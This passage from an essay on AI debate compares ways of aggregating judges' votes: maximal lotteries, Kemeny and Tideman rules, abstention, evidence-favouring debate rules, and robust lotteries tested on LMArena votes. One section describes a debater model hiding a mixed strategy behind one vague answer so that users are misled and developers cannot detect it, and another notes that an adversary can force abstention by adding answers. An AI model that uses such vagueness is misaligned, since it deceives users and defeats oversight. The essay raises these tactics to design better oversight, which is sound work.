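How much a list helps depends on whether the user can check it. An engineer who can undo one suspected bug at a time will find the real one after at most two tests, if it is on the list. A user who can't test anything still has to make the choice that the debate was supposed to make for them. The list can also leave out the true answer. On the panel where T' (the right bug with a false detail) loses to G by a single vote, the published answers would be T', F and G.

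### One vague answer instead of several clear ones

Laslier (2000), in *Interpretation of electoral mixed strategies*, points out that a mixed strategy in an election can be an unclear platform that combines several policies, rather than a random move. Each voter identifies the party with just one of these policies, and the number of voters who identify it with a given policy is proportional to that policy's importance in the platform.

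A debater could do the same with one vague answer that mostly suggests T, partly suggests G and slightly suggests F. Suppose each judge independently takes it to mean T with probability 5/9, G with probability 3/9 and F with probability 1/9. The debater's expected majority margin is then the same as if it had drawn one clear answer with those probabilities. Vote-share scoring therefore gives a debater no reason to prefer clear answers drawn at random to a single vague one.

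This would make a mixed equilibrium harder to detect, because a developer who sampled the model a thousand times might get nearly the same text each time. It would also be worse for users than a random draw. Of nine users who read the same answer, about five would believe T, three G and one F, and asking the model again would not reveal the disagreement. Developers can prevent this by making each debater commit to one specific answer before arguing, and by having judges penalise any answer that fits more than one bug.

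### Kemeny's rule

A deterministic rule always gives the same answer for the same votes. The minimax rule picks T, because T's worst defeat is the smallest. Kemeny's rule also picks T. The eleven judges each compared three pairs of answers, making 33 pairwise judgements, and T comes first in the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them.

| Ranking | T against F | F against G | T against G | Total contradicted |
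|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, F, G | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| F, G, T | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| F, T, G | 7 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| G, T, F | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| T, G, F | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| G, F, T | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 |

In a cycle of three answers, this amounts to overturning the smallest majority, here the one-vote win of G over T.

Twenty answers have about 2.4 quintillion possible rankings, and no known method finds the best one efficiently in every case. Tideman's rule is much simpler. It adds up the margins of each answer's defeats, which come to 1 for T, 3 for F and 5 for G, and picks the answer with the smallest total. Elkind and Shah prove in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that the best ranking headed by this winner contradicts at most twice as many judgements as Kemeny's ranking does. In simulations with five or seven options, it contradicted on average less than 0.3 per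 cent more judgements than Kemeny's.

The usual argument for Kemeny's rule rests on the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century proposal that there is a correct ranking, which each voter sees imperfectly. In the standard version of this model, a judge considers each pair separately and orders it correctly with probability p, which is above one half and the same for every judge and every pair. If the judgements form a cycle, the judge starts again. The probability of the panel's votes, given a correct ranking, is then proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of judgements that the ranking contradicts and φ = (1 − p)/p. Since φ is less than 1, the ranking with the fewest contradictions makes the votes most probable. If p is 0.6, φ is 2/3, and the votes are (3/2)² = 2.25 times as probable under the ranking T, F, G as under the next-best ranking, F, G, T.

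However, a user wants the best answer, not a whole ranking. If every ranking was equally likely beforehand, the probability that an answer is best is proportional to the sum of φ^d over the rankings that put it first. Divided by their common factor φ¹³, these sums are 1 + φ⁵ for T, φ² + φ³ for F and φ⁴ + φ⁷ for G.

| | T | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being best, judges right 51% of the time | 34.7% | 34.6% | 30.7% |
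| Probability of being best, judges right 60% of the time | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Probability of being best, judges right 80% of the time | 92% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Weight in the maximal lottery | 56% | 11% | 33% |

T is ahead of F at every accuracy above one half, because its sum exceeds F's by (1 − φ²)(1 − φ³), which is positive. A developer who accepts the model can therefore choose T without knowing how good the judges are. On other panels, the most likely answer changes with p. Elkind and Shah suggest returning every answer that is most likely at some accuracy, and in their simulations this gave a single answer more than 80 per cent of the time.

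When judges are nearly perfect, the answer at the top of Kemeny's ranking is the one most likely to be best. When they are barely better than chance, the answer most likely to be best is always a Borda winner, which may not be Kemeny's top answer. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, notes that even a Condorcet winner is not always the answer most likely to be best, contrary to what Condorcet claimed. According to Elkind and Shah, Young's own calculation of the likeliest winner seems flawed because it uses a model in which the truth itself may be cyclic.

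### When the error model fails

On a factual question, the model's weakest assumption is that F and G have a correct order. Neither bug crashed the server, so neither is the better answer. Suppose instead that judges are right with probability p when one of the two answers is true, and equally likely to prefer either when both are false. Then only the votes that involve an answer count for or against it. T and F each won 12 of their 22 individual comparisons, and G won 9. T and F therefore tie for every value of p, as they do under the Borda rule. If p is 60 per cent, T and F each have a 44 per cent probability of being true, and G has a 13 per cent probability.

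T's advantage over F in Kemeny's model came entirely from the 8 to 3 vote between F and G. If T is best, that vote can reflect a real difference between the two false answers. If F is best, the false answers are T and G, and a real difference between them explains their nearly even 6 to 5 vote less well. If we assume that there are no real differences between false answers, the votes no longer favour T over F. Naming T is then right 44 per cent of the time, and drawing from the lottery is right exactly a third of the time.

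Judges may also be better at some comparisons than others. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* drops the assumption of equal accuracy. It shows that the most likely ranking can then differ from Kemeny's and may not put a Condorcet winner first. Suppose the worked panel's judges are right 60 per cent of the time when comparing T with F or F with G, but 80 per cent of the time when comparing T with G. The one-vote win of G over T is then stronger evidence than the three-vote win of T over F, and the most likely ranking becomes F, G, T.

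Each vote provides less evidence when judges share errors. If the eleven judges are AI models worth about 2.2 independent votes, one rough correction is to shrink every count of contradictions to a fifth of its size. Kemeny's model at 60 per cent accuracy then gives T 36 per cent, F 36 per cent and G 28 per cent, which is close to the even split we would assume without any votes.

For questions such as which bug to fix first, the true ranking might be cyclic, since one bug can be worse on cost, another on speed and another on risk. Elkind and Shah study a version of the model that allows this by giving each pair its own correct order, independent of the others. An answer that leads by m votes is then truly better with probability 1/(1 + φ^m). At 60 per cent accuracy, T is better than F with probability 0.77, F than G with 0.88, and G than T with 0.60. T therefore has a 31 per cent chance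 of being better than both rivals, F 20 per cent and G 7 per cent. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases, no best answer exists.

A deterministic rule depends on such assumptions, and its answer can also change completely when one judge changes their ranking. If one judge switches from T, F, G to F, G, T, the answer becomes F under both the minimax rule and Kemeny's rule. The maximal lottery would still give T a probability of 5/9, and only the probabilities of F and G would change, to 3/9 and 1/9.

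### Saying nothing

Abstaining is the only response that never gives the user a false answer. Whether to abstain depends on how harmful a false answer is. If a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, a false one −c and silence 0, the system should name T only when the probability that T is true exceeds c/(1 + c). With Kemeny's model and judges who are right 60 per cent of the time, that means naming T if c is below about 1.13. Assuming instead that F and G are simply both false lowers the limit to 0.77. When c is close to 1, the decision therefore depends on a modelling assumption that can't be tested with the votes of eleven judges.

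A single vote can decide whether there is a cycle or a Condorcet winner without greatly changing the probability that an answer is best. If one of the judges who rank the answers in the order G, T, F swapped the first two, the cycle would disappear, but T's probability of being best, in Kemeny's model at 60 per cent accuracy, would rise only from 53 to 65 per cent. A system that abstains on the cycle should therefore probably also abstain, or at least express doubt, when a Condorcet winner depends on a single vote, rather than follow the simpler rule of answering whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

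Abstaining on cycles also lets anyone who can add an answer stop the system from answering. An adversary who cannot make a lie win might do this to keep the user from hearing the truth. When T and F are the only answers, T, the true one, wins by 7 to 4, but adding G creates a cycle, so the system abstains.

### A rule that favours the side with more evidence

All these responses take the judges' verdicts as given. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, ask what rule a judge should announce before the debate begins. In their model, two agents each want to win, and the judge wants the agent with the better case to win but doesn't know which one that is. The judge can verify any argument, so the state of the world limits what each agent can say. The rule sets each agent's probability of winning for every pair of arguments, and the agents choose their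 arguments simultaneously. When the judge has no prior reason to favour either agent, the error of a rule is the probability that the wrong one wins.

The main example is a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other. The politician has no time to study them all, so two opposed economists each submit four examples for checking. Both can easily find four, so the politician can't tell from honest examples alone which side has more support. Now suppose the politician announces a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with 32 examples is much more likely to be able to meet it, even though the length of a name has nothing to do with wages.

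A more systematic version ranks every possible set of four examples at random, with each economist's sets labelled separately, and the higher-ranked submission wins. An economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 sets of four, while one with 8 can make only 70. The economist with 8 therefore holds the highest-ranked available set with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2 per cent. If each submitted only one example, that economist would win 8/40 of the time, or 20 per cent. Asking for sets of four raises the stronger side's advantage from 4:1 to more than 500:1.

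This works even if the economists don't know each other's examples. If they do know them, the politician can do better by highlighting about 0.45 per cent of the sets at random. A highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one, and a coin tossed in advance decides between each pair of highlighted sets. On average the stronger side has about 162 highlighted sets available, and the weaker side usually has none. If the weaker side has one or two, the stronger side can almost certainly find a set that beats them all. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this kind has an error of at most 0.0035 per cent.

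Suppose the better side always has at least m arguments and the other side at most n. When the agents know each other's arguments, the smallest achievable error falls faster than any fixed power of n/m. When they don't, random ranking guarantees an error of at most n/(m + n), and in some games no rule can achieve an error below n/(2m).

These rules are nearly perfect when the better side has far more evidence. Deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Heckett and Conitzer prove this by translating logical formulas into debates. In some scenarios one agent should win by giving the value of a variable, and in others the opponent should win by naming a variable whose value makes part of the formula true. A rule can get every scenario right only if some assignment of values makes the whole formula true, and finding such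 an assignment is known to be hard. Computing the error of a given rule is much easier, because it only requires solving a zero-sum game for each scenario.

They also show that the best rule may make the agents randomise. In one example, the judge copies the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors and errs 5 per cent of the time, while any rule that leads both agents to play fixed arguments errs at least 10 per cent of the time. A mixed equilibrium therefore does not always mean that the debate is badly designed.

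Suppose 32 of the server's log entries support T, 8 support F and 8 support G, and the judges adopt the random ranking of sets of four. T then beats either rival 99.8 per cent of the time, so the cycle disappears and both debaters state T. If F or G were true and had the 32 entries instead, it would win just as reliably, so success no longer depends on the true answer's position in the old cycle.

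It depends instead on the truth having more evidence that the judges can check. If a misleading log file contains 32 genuine entries that seem to implicate G, the rule will choose G 99.8 per cent of the time. The rule also ignores the quality of evidence, so one decisive crash report counts no more than any other entry. The judges would also have to follow the announced ranking even when they thought the other side had argued better.

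Real debates raise two further problems. The full table for the economists has about 65 million rows and as many columns. When debaters take turns, the judge sees only what they said, not how they would have replied to something else, so some rules are impossible to enforce. Heckett and Conitzer leave both problems open, along with debates among three or more agents.

### Protecting every group of judges

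Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, keep the lottery but change what it must be robust to. They study how to choose among AI models when different groups of users prefer different ones, and show that a maximal lottery can depend heavily on who happens to vote.

In one example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Within each group, all the margins are equal. If English speakers cast 51 per cent of the votes, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If their share falls to 49 per cent, the pooled votes form a cycle, and the formula for three answers roughly halves model 1's probability, giving models 1 and 3 about 49.5 per cent each and model 2 the remaining 1 per cent.

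A robust lottery maximises its worst average margin across opponents and a range of possible electorates. A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the electorate's weight may move between groups. At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 the lottery has to protect each group as if it were the whole electorate. A linear program somewhat larger than the usual one finds the solution. No lottery can guarantee a win rate above 50 per cent.

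Khalaf and colleagues tested this on about 37,000 votes cast between April and July 2025 on LMArena, a public site where people compare two models' responses. They grouped the votes by prompt language. The maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was strongest on average but did noticeably worse in some languages. An earlier version of their paper, with ρ = 1, gives 36.3 per cent to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7 to DeepSeek R1, 27.4 to an experimental Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7 to Opus 4.

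On votes not used to compute the lottery, the robust version raised the win rate of the worst-served language group and modestly lowered that of the best-served group. It was also more stable. Its overall win rate was about 2 percentage points lower on the new votes than on the old ones, compared with about 6 points lower for the maximal lottery.

Some of the apparent disagreement between languages may be chance. The comparison between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4 had the highest rate of reversal. English speakers preferred Opus 4, while the other three groups preferred Gemini. But that finding is based on 54 English comparisons, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and only 5 Chinese.

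Robust lotteries do not satisfy population-consistency, one of the two conditions that single out the maximal lottery. A lottery that is robust for each of two sets of groups may not be robust for the merged set, because a different group may become the worst-served. Its worst margin in the merged set is still at least the average of its guaranteed margins in the two original sets.

On the worked panel, suppose again that the six judges who prefer G to T read the misleading log and the other five did not. With ρ = 1, a robust lottery gives T probability 1/2 and can divide the rest between F and G in any way. Its worst win rate in either group is 25 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the maximal lottery. This would be a small gain in fairness if the judges were choosing a restaurant, but on the question of the server it lowers the true answer's probability from 5/9 to 1/2 to satisfy judges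 who are mistaken.

If one of the two judges who rank the answers G, T, F is corrected and moves T to the top, the maximal lottery selects T every time. The robust lottery remains a compromise and selects T only 60 per cent of the time, because five of the six judges who read the log still prefer G.
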